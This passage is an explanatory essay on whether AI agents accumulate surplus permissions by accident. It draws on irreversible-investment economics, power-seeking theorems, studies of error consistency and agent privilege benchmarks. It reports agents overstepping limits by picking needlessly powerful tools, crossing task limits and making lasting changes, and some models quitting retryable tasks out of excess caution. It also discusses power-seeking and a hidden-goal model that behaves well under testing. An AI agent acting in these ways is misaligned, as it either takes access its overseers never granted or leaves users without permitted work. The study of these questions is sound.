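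The firm buys machines only when it must in order to stop the revenue from one more machine rising above a certain hurdle, c. When demand falls, the firm simply keeps what it has. Its stock of machines at time t therefore depends on the highest demand so far:

K_t = (c/h)^(−1/γ) × max X_s, for all s up to t.

Here X_s is demand at time s, h is a constant that reflects wages and the firm's market, and γ sets how fast the revenue from an extra machine falls as the firm buys more. If the firm could sell machines at the price it paid, its stock would instead follow current demand, X_t, and the hurdle would be only the interest on the price of a machine.

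Irreversibility affects a firm's capital stock in two opposing ways. Because a slump may leave the firm with machines it can't sell, it requires a higher return before buying and so buys fewer. Abel and Eberly call this the *user-cost effect*. When a slump comes, the firm has too many machines because it can't sell those it bought in better times. They call this the *hangover effect*. Each purchase made sense when the firm made it, so the excess isn't a sign of bad management.

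Suppose a firm that can resell its machines holds one for each unit of demand, and the user-cost effect makes a firm that can't resell buy a third fewer. If demand goes from 100 to 150 and then to 90, the first firm has 100 machines, then 150, then 90. The second has 67, then 100, and still has 100 when demand falls, so it has fewer machines than the first in the boom and more in the slump.

Its long-run average stock can therefore be larger or smaller than the flexible firm's. The hangover effect multiplies the average by 1 + σ²/(2μ), while the user-cost effect multiplies it by a fraction that also depends on the interest rate. The table gives both factors for three firms that differ only in their circumstances.

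| Interest rate | Average growth of demand | Volatility of demand | User-cost effect | Hangover effect | Stock compared with a flexible firm's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9% | 20% | × 0.60 | × 1.69 | 1% more |
| 10% | 2.5% | 20% | × 0.67 | × 1.80 | 20% more |
| 10% | 9% | 42% | × 0.43 | × 1.98 | 14% less |

The user-cost effect is large because a slightly higher hurdle rules out many purchases. In the second row, a hurdle 11 per cent above the flexible firm's reduces purchases by a third. Greater uncertainty strengthens both effects, so it can raise or lower the long-run average stock relative to the flexible firm's. But in this model the hangover effect is always below 2, and the user-cost effect never falls below about 0.37. Being unable to sell therefore cannot double the long-run average stock.

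Bentolila and Bertola (1990), who studied workers whom firms could not easily dismiss, had appeared to show that irreversibility always raises the average stock. Abel and Eberly found that the 1990 paper's statistic overstated the increase, because it did not account for the fact that firms are most overstocked, relative to their needs, when demand is low and those needs are small. Irreversibility does always raise the average amount of capital per worker, since a firm in a slump can lay off workers but cannot sell its machines.

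Without foresight, the firm in the second row would buy machines as though it could resell them, and would end up with 80 per cent more than a flexible firm instead of 20 per cent more. The hangover effect is a case of gains outlasting losses, and the user-cost effect occurs because the firm expects this and buys less. A quartermaster who orders blankets by mistake makes no such allowance, so the hangover effect on his stock is not reduced.

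The model also rests on assumptions that favour a large stock. The firm can't resell its machines at any price, and they never wear out. If they did, the hangover from an old boom would gradually fade. The shocks are also asymmetric, because Abel and Eberly require μ to exceed half of σ², which makes the logarithm of demand trend upwards. In the second row, demand typically grows by 0.5 per cent a year. Much of the firm's long-run growth is therefore an ordinary response to a growing market.

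Suppose that demand is equally likely to rise or fall by one unit at each change, and that each unit requires one machine. If a firm uses idle machines from earlier peaks before buying new ones, its stock follows the highest level demand has reached. After 10,000 changes, the stock is on average about 80 machines above its starting level, and it continues to grow, but more and more slowly. A firm that bought a new machine at every rise would have added about 5,000. Checking for idle machines before buying can therefore turn steady accumulation into slow growth, even if the firm never sells a machine.

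### Random goals and random errors

A camp keeps its wood because it doesn't yet know something about the world. A related argument about AI agents starts from other people's uncertainty about the agent's goal. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many situations most possible goals would lead an agent to keep its options open. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and then criticises their theorems.

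The agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. A reward one step later counts for δ times as much, where δ is less than 1, so a patient agent is one with δ close to 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − δ)/δ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted, and R(s) is the reward from s itself. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence. E averages over all the goals the agent might have, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as δ approaches 1.

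One theorem shows that if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from a second, the first state has at least as much power under most goals. Here "most" means that, among all possible reshufflings of any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many favour the first state as the second. Another theorem gives the same result for which act is best, provided that the two acts lead to regions that the agent could not reach otherwise.

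Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single room, where the agent will remain shut down for ever. The right path leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the agent can pick any one of them and stay there. If the agent ranks the four rooms in random order, there is a 75 per cent chance that its favourite is on the right and that it goes that way, although nothing in its goal concerns power or survival.

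Turner later extended the result to agents that don't look for the best outcome. An agent that lists every room it considers good enough and picks one of them at random also goes right 75 per cent of the time. So does an agent that picks the room it likes least. For all these agents, if two rooms swap values, the agent's chances of choosing them also swap.

An agent that makes random errors lacks this property. If it tosses a coin at the fork, it goes right half the time, whatever the rooms are worth to it. The difference can be much larger over a longer route. Suppose the corridor lies beyond ten junctions, and a wrong turn at any of them leads to the shutdown room. An agent with a random goal and a map still reaches the corridor 75 per cent of the time, while one that tosses a coin at every junction reaches it about once in a thousand attempts.

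A random goal stays the same from one step to the next, so the agent's later choices don't undo its earlier ones, whereas each random error is independent of the one before. The software agent's mistakes about permissions are independent in this way, and how much a permission would allow it to do doesn't affect whether it keeps that permission by accident. At the fork, by contrast, the number of rooms decides the direction, and the agent would turn right even if no gain ever outlasted a loss. Random acts can also have a direction if more of the possible acts lead up than down, as with the mutations that deepen a protein's dependence, but such acts are not symmetric.

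Repeated trials could distinguish agents with random goals from agents that toss a coin. If a thousand agents with random goals faced the same fork ten times each, about 750 would go right and 250 would go left every time. Almost none of a thousand coin-tossing agents would go the same way all ten times. An observer who saw each agent only once might mistake a mixture of fixed goals for a mild tendency to err upwards.

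### How much the number of options can predict

The 75 per cent figure depends on the choice that remains after the agent turns right. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires come at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another. He proves that, in a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If a lottery, rather than the agent, picked the room in the corridor, the agent would be as likely to prefer the single room on the left as the corridor.

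Gallow does find a bias when further choices follow. In his example, an agent can either take the day's prize and end the game or wait for the next day's prize. With 30 prizes, only one plan involves taking the first, so an agent with random desires has about a 97 per cent chance of waiting on the first day. This assumes the agent settles on a complete plan at the start and keeps to it. He also finds that the agent tends to preserve its desires and to prefer acts that leave less to chance.

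But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Waiting for a later prize keeps more choices open without giving the agent more of anything. An agent that improves its own mind might even leave more to chance, since it could not foresee what it would choose afterwards. On this account, a preference for options leads to a larger stock only where the larger stock provides the options.

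Tarsney gives the power-seeking argument more credit. If one position lets an agent bring about every combination of probabilities that another allows, and some others, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the second in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to prefer it and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get it.

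Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose, for example, that there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes prefers the first position, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it only a 92 per cent chance. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of 11 per cent.

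This difficulty lessens for an agent that could realistically gain near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with nearly every goal. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less informative about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and usually means giving up other things. He also points out that one agent can have power without reducing another's. For example, if several friends would each happily accept whatever pizza the others suggested, each of them has complete power over the order.

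Thorstad doubts that counting options predicts much. He imagines replacing the shutdown room with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it might count sheep in different ways. With enough such states, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland is the better choice for most goals, so designers could make an agent harmless by telling it about the place. If that seems absurd because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would choose.

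This is a serious objection to reading the 75 per cent as a forecast. The figure depends on the three rooms to the right of the fork differing in ways that the agent might care about. If the agent were indifferent between them, they would amount to one room, and the odds would be even. The theorem remains true, but anyone applying it has to justify the list of states before counting them.

Thorstad also questions why anyone should reshuffle an agent's goals at all. Suppose Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping those two values on paper doesn't show that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts increases the number of reshuffled goals that favour a crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one. Similarly, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) objects that the theorems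 assume almost nothing about the people who design AI agents, and so show at most that designers need to use some judgement.

The strength of this objection depends on how well training works. If training reliably gives an agent something close to the intended goal, the proportion of all conceivable goals that favour keeping options open is irrelevant. If training often fails to do so, that proportion may help predict which goals agents end up with instead. Tarsney leaves open how difficult it will be to train agents well, but remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of a superintelligent agent seeking power would be enough to worry about.

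Wanting to keep options open also falls short of wanting to take control. Turner and colleagues proved results about avoiding shutdown and only conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his aims, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent may likewise find power useful without wanting it enough to do great harm. The theorems therefore give some reason to expect agents to prefer having more options, but little to think that preference would be unlimited.

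### Reversible acts and patient agents

The theorem about acts concerns choices that close off a region for good. Where an agent can go back, patience makes the difference in power small. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that power does too, and that an agent in a poor state can reach a better one in k steps. It loses at most k steps' worth of reward on the way, so V differs between the two states by no more than k. The difference in power is therefore at most

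(k + 1)(1 − δ)/δ,

where the extra 1 allows for the rewards of the two states themselves. This shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. If the better state is ten steps away, the difference is at most about 0.11 when δ is 0.99 and about 0.001 when it is 0.9999. To a very patient agent, a detour of ten steps hardly matters.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's permissions. Suppose an agent has finished with a permission but has a 5 per cent chance of needing it again. If getting it back takes three working weeks, or 120 hours, giving it up causes an average delay of six hours. If getting it back takes one hour, the average delay is three minutes. Even a slight reason to return the permission, such as an instruction to hold no more than necessary, could then outweigh the reason to keep it.

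Quick restoration thus weakens the case for deliberate hoarding, but it increases accidental accumulation. Suppose that each week a group of agents gains ten unneeded permissions and loses ten needed ones by mistake, and that an unneeded permission lasts 20 weeks on average. If administrators take three weeks to restore a missing permission, the agents end up with an average of 170 permissions too many. If administrators cut the delay to an hour, the surplus rises to about 200, because the losses are corrected almost at once while the gains last just as long. If unneeded permissions also expired after a week, the surplus would settle at about 10.

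## Evidence from AI agents

The software agent whose mistakes split evenly is hypothetical. Real agents may err mostly in one direction, and their losses may last as long as their gains. Researchers have measured how consistent language models' errors are and how often agents use more authority than a task requires. They have much less evidence of how often agents use too little, and no study seems to have compared how long the two kinds of error last.

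### How consistent the errors are

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that fails a task repeatedly fails in the same way each time. They usually had each model attempt a task at least 30 times, and they split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over all tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes on every attempt, and 1 if all its error comes from scatter around its average answer.

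The coding tasks provide the simplest example. An agent repairs a fault in a program, and automatic tests then check the repair, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose the agent passes a particular test in 60 per cent of its attempts. Its average score of 0.6 is 0.4 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the error-incoherence is 0.24/(0.16 + 0.24), or 60 per cent. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so it is 90 per cent for an agent that fails one time in ten and zero for an agent that always fails.

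Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software and responded to questions about AI safety. In every setting, their errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had less consistent errors than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

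The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models, and perhaps less so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

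Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world can rarely average its attempts this way, because real actions are often irreversible and it cannot restore everything and try again. They add that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. In the random walk, this corresponds to a widening spread, but whether an agent's stock grows depends on whether its irreversible acts are more often gains or losses.

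*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also finds more variance on long tasks, but mainly among the strongest models. Across ten models and 23,392 attempts, the average success rate fell from 76 per cent on short tasks to 52 per cent on very long ones. The four models that did best on long tasks had at least 2.37 times as much variance on them as on short tasks, while the other six had less than 1.3 times as much. The change in success rates may explain part of this. The variance of pass-or-fail results more than triples when a model's success rate falls from 95 to 80 per cent, but drops by 70 per cent when the rate falls from 54 to 8 per cent, because the model then fails nearly every time.

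Other errors are far from random. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports a test in which models followed paths in an image and answered with a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model, whereas independent guesses would hardly ever match.

Failures also come in clumps. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on computer tasks with several checks each. Every model passed all the checks, or failed at least four, more often than it would have if failures were independent. If mistakes about permissions clump in the same way, the net change in permissions varies more. Fifty independent mistakes, each equally likely to add or remove a permission, give a net change with a standard deviation of about 7. If the mistakes come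 in ten groups of five, and all the mistakes in a group go the same way, the standard deviation is about 16. The average does not change, but it takes longer to tell a drift from chance.

### The dispute over error-incoherence

Critics' first objection to the Hägele paper was to the name it originally gave its measure, "incoherence". They pointed out that a model can vary between attempts without being confused about its goals, and that in some games the best strategy is to choose moves at random. Hägele and colleagues later adopted a narrower term and explained that the measure describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes or how consistent its successes are.

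Another objection was that the paper's summary gave too much weight to the cases in which larger models were less consistent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. He concluded only that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent, and he considered the effect of length much better established.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) has since strengthened the critics' case about size. It shows that error-incoherence is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that differ from the right answer. A model that is right eight times and wrong once therefore scores 100 per cent. The largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had higher error-incoherence than the smallest, but on four alternative measures the largest model scored lower than the smallest in every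 family. Whether larger models look more erratic depends heavily on how incoherence is defined.

One critic suggested that the finding about length is trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes count as variance. That does not follow for the coding tasks, where an agent that failed each test more often would have a lower error-incoherence. A subtler objection to comparing long and short attempts at the same question is that a long argument may make more of the possible answers look plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. This is a fair point about the cause, but it matters less to someone who only wants to predict how an agent will fail on long jobs.

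The sharpest disagreement was about superintelligence. A critic imagined a very capable model whose errors were tiny and nearly all variance, and asked why anyone should find that reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein answered that if such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, the goal would at least differ between copies and from one moment to the next. He made an exception for models that developers had trained towards the wrong goal. He also argued that a model's hidden goal would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. The critic replied that such a model could behave well while people were testing it.

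The critic seems right that tests with known answers cannot rule out a model's hidden goal, and Hägele and colleagues accept that their need for well-defined targets limits what they can say about hidden objectives. Variance may also have several sources. Another essay, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

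### Why inconsistent errors can still add up

An agent can accumulate surplus permissions even when most of its error is variance. Suppose it keeps one permission too many after 10 per cent of its jobs and never gives up one it needs. Its average surplus per job is 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01, while the variance is 0.09. The error-incoherence is therefore 90 per cent, even though every mistake goes the same way. If nobody reverses the mistakes, the agent will have about 100 surplus permissions after 1,000 jobs, with a standard deviation of only 9.5.

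Another agent keeps one too many after 5 per cent of its jobs and gives up one too many after another 5 per cent. Its error-incoherence is 100 per cent, and its average stock does not change. The two agents' scores differ by 10 percentage points, but only the first agent accumulates steadily.

Over n independent jobs, the expected gain is n times the bias and the spread is the square root of n times the variance. The two are equal when n is the variance divided by the squared bias. If I is the error-incoherence, this can be written as

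n = I/(1 − I).

At 90 per cent, the expected gain exceeds the spread after nine jobs, and at 99.9 per cent, after about a thousand. An agent can therefore look almost entirely erratic on any single job and still move steadily in one direction over a few months of work.

Published scores contain even less information about direction, because they record whether an answer was right, not whether the agent took too much or too little. Two agents that failed the same jobs would receive the same score even if one always kept too many permissions and the other always dropped too many. Randomness and symmetry are also separate properties, so measuring one does not reveal the other. For example, an agent might keep one permission too many after every database job and drop one too many after every website job. Its errors would be consistent, with an error-incoherence of zero, but they would also be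 symmetric if the two kinds of job were equally common.

### Too much access and too little

The best-known tests of the direction of agents' errors measure only overreach. Yang and colleagues found overreach to be common on one of them, ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used a needlessly powerful tool in fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks, whereas the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 65 per cent.

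Much of this behaviour was a response to weaker tools failing. These tools at first returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool immediately in only 5 tasks, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. General safety training did not reliably help. After one form of it, a Qwen model became far less willing to carry out harmful requests, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50 to 61 per cent.

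Newer models have similar problems. *FORTIS* (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, would choose the least powerful "skill" that would suffice. A skill is a package of instructions that also limits which tools the agent should use. According to the summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, the models often took more authority than they needed, especially when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents requests that left out important details. The agents mostly guessed and carried on, and in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs they crossed at least one limit on what they should do.

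None of these figures measures a rate of acquisition. An agent in ToolPrivBench has all six tools from the start, so its stock is the same whichever it chooses. Overreach raises the stock only if the agent obtains something it did not have or creates something that lasts. People could prevent many such gains by refusing permission, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* reports Anthropic's finding that users accepted about 93 per cent of the permission prompts they saw. Many of those requests were no doubt reasonable, but a mistaken one probably has a good chance of being accepted too.

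A follow-up study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), provides partial evidence about the opposite error. It ran the 544 tasks on eight models and also recorded whether the agents finished them. Each weaker tool failed on the first call and worked on the second, so an agent could complete every task by retrying the same tool. The table gives the results for the five larger models without special instructions.

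| Model | Used a stronger tool | Finished with weaker tools only | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 51% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63% | 4% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 6% | 7% |

Claude usually tried each weaker tool once, received three temporary errors and stopped, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. Kimi nearly always finished, but it seldom did so without using a stronger tool. If stopping counts as using too little authority, Claude used too little ten times as often as it used too much, and Kimi did roughly the reverse.

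That count is only a rough guide. Stopping to report a fault may be correct, and DeepSeek often ended a task without calling any tool, which may not have been caution. Each model also attempted each task only once under each set of conditions. Still, the models clearly do not all err in the same direction, and a study that recorded only overreach would not have shown this.

The totals for stronger tools are also much higher than those from ToolPrivBench's own measure, which stops counting once an agent has tried all three weaker tools, even though a second try would have worked. By that measure, Kimi overreached in only 18 per cent of the tasks.

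The direction is easy to change, so an agent's tendency to overreach depends partly on how its operators set it up. Labelling each tool with its level of privilege mostly made the models try more of the weaker tools before turning to a stronger one. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry failed tools had a greater effect. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51 per cent of the tasks without a stronger tool, up from 19 per cent.

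AuthBench directly scores two kinds of error, granting too much permission and granting too little, and leading models made both. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* describes how a model reads each of the benchmark's 120 tasks and lists the files that an agent would need to read, write or run. When models reasoned for longer, each erred more consistently in its own way, some by granting too much and others by granting too little. This differs from the pattern that Hägele and colleagues found, and suggests that longer reasoning may strengthen a model's tendency to grant too much or too little permission, even if it makes other errors more erratic.

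In a smaller test reported in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a language model labelled which permissions each of 60 requests required. After people had reviewed the disagreements, the model's only remaining error was to withhold a required permission, in 4.4 per cent of cases. The paper treats this as the safer way to fail, but predicts that companies will adjust the balance in practice because missing permissions disrupt work.

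Symmetric errors would therefore be something of a coincidence in any particular model. A company that used several models might find that their leanings partly offset each other, but it could not assume so. Training scores do not always encourage balance either. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning*, a small model learned to take less unnecessary authority, which cut the share of attempts with excess authority from 4.6 to 0.8 per cent. The measure of excess counted taking too little authority as zero, so a shortfall affected the model's score only if it did some other harm, such as making the task fail.

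An older line of research tests whether language models prefer adding to removing, as people do in the Lego experiments. In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) described a five-brick and a four-brick Lego tower to models and asked how to make them equal with the fewest pieces. Adding a brick and removing one are equally good answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick all 1,000 times and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76 per cent of its valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98 per cent of the time. When a larger Llama model had to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter, it nearly always added one.

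These results show strong habits, but not a general bias towards accumulation. The Llama result was in the opposite direction, and all the models are now more than two years old. Both answers were also correct, so neither choice was a mistake. A model's tendency to add bricks may not extend to keeping passwords.

### What agents leave behind

Some agents choose lasting effects when temporary ones would do. In 91 of the ToolPrivBench tasks, the stronger tools made a permanent or long-lasting change although the task called for a temporary or reversible one. Use of these tools ranged from 6.6 per cent of the tasks for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 52.7 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7. Of the five kinds of overreach that Yang and colleagues distinguished, this was the most frequent for both of these models and for GPT-5.2. The tools were simulated, so the figures measure how often agents chose a lasting effect,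 not how long any effect lasted.

How long an agent's changes last depends greatly on where it makes them. *Planarian* (2026), which presents a system for managing what agents change, distinguishes files and programs on the agent's own machine from changes to outside services. Agents often work inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer that the software around the agent deletes when the task ends. An unneeded program installed there disappears within hours, but an account the agent creates with an outside company remains after the container is deleted.

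*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing a step from an agent's conversation does not undo a file the agent wrote or a request it sent during that step. The step may also leave a trace in the agent's own memory, because the servers that run models store intermediate results from earlier text to save time. In 25 of 63 audited cases, leftovers from a cancelled step changed a later decision even though the step's text was no longer in the conversation. Rebuilding the store fixed the problem every time, so this kind of persistence is easy to end once somebody knows about it.

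Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also create new effects. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, an agent restored by its operator may word its requests slightly differently the second time, so outside services may treat them as new and carry them out again. A payment could then be made twice or an account created twice, and the agent may regain an authority it had already used up.

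The same survey describes "permission drift", in which an access token stays valid after the consent behind it ends, or an agent reuses a permission for a purpose that nobody approved. It found almost no work on making such tokens expire when the authority behind them ends. This suggests that gains in access last a long time, but the lack of research does not show how many tokens persist, since many companies set expiry dates through their ordinary login systems.

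Information can be as hard to remove as access. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attempts to make models and agents forget information. In one test, a search of the agent's memory no longer found the deleted item, but according to the review, an empty search does not prove that the item has stopped influencing the agent's answers. Another study looked for traces after deletion but did not follow the agents long enough to see whether deleted items came back.

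Mistakes in an agent's notes to itself may either fade or come to dominate them. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied memories that agents write and rely on. With five modest-sized models, the runs tended to end at one of two extremes, with few in between. The researchers predicted that the problem would vanish in frontier models, but they also found it in a small test of two of them. An average over many runs would describe hardly any of them well. The same is true of the camps that either close or become permanent depots.

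Losses can last too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), another survey, discusses Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a self-defeating loop and rarely recovers. These agents are trying to make money, so their profits aren't evidence of accidental accumulation. But their collapses show that an agent's own confusion can make a loss permanent when nobody steps in. The case for accumulation rests on losses being repaired faster, and that depends on somebody or something noticing them.

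Agents often learn of their errors from their environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) had people label every step of 2,620 runs as correct or incorrect. Coding agents generally didn't notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and failed tests revealed them. Agents that operated a computer through its screen more often noticed that something was wrong but remained stuck, because they received less useful feedback.

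For permissions, such messages may work like the hospital nurses' complaints. A missing permission produces an error but a surplus one does not, so coding agents may restore missing permissions much more often than they remove surplus ones. This is an inference, because the study did not separate mistakes that removed permissions from mistakes that added them.

Habits may also persist. According to *Always-On Agents*, stored biases can build up and increasingly skew which tools an agent selects. A preference for certain tools is not a resource, but if earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, the mistakes are not independent, unlike those in the fair walk.

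### The missing measurement

Testing whether an agent accumulates access by accident would require tracking both kinds of mistake in the same workplace and recording when somebody reverses each one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate limits on agents' access, and recommends counting wrongful refusals as well as prevented attacks. *SudoBench* tests for both kinds of mistake with 135 pairs of scenarios in which the same request is permissible in one and not in the other. A model must get both right, so an agent that always refused or always complied would fail every pair. Such tests can measure how symmetric the errors are, but they end before anyone could reverse one.

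Company records alone would be misleading, because they mostly contain the mistakes that people noticed. The hospital's records would show 450 missing permissions and only 25 surplus ones. Anyone who relied on them would conclude that the IT desk grants far too little access, when its errors are symmetric and the staff hold hundreds of surplus permissions.

Researchers therefore need a way to find surplus permissions that nobody has complained about. *Aletheia* (2026) offers one for coding agents. It runs a task with all the permissions specified in a set of instructions, then repeats the task from the same files with one permission removed. If the result still passes the same tests, the task probably did not need that permission. However, a permission that is useless today may be necessary next month, and an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next for unrelated reasons. Repeated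 runs over a range of typical tasks would reduce both problems.

An experiment could then isolate the effect of persistence. With the company's consent, researchers could give a group of agents 100 harmless permissions they do not need and take away 100 that they do need, matched for importance. They would record how many of each kind of mistake remained uncorrected after a day, a week, a month and so on. Because the two kinds would start out equal in number, any later difference would come from unequal correction. A separate count of mistakes the researchers did not introduce would show how often each kind occurs naturally.

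To learn whether the surplus levels off or keeps growing steadily, the researchers would also have to continue the study until after the latest expiry date and at least one full access review, then count the surplus permissions that were left. Suppose that after four weeks people had restored 95 of the missing permissions and withdrawn 8 of the surplus ones. Gains would be outlasting losses, but the remaining 92 surplus permissions might all expire at the end of the year, in which case the surplus would level off, or they might remain for as long as the company existed.
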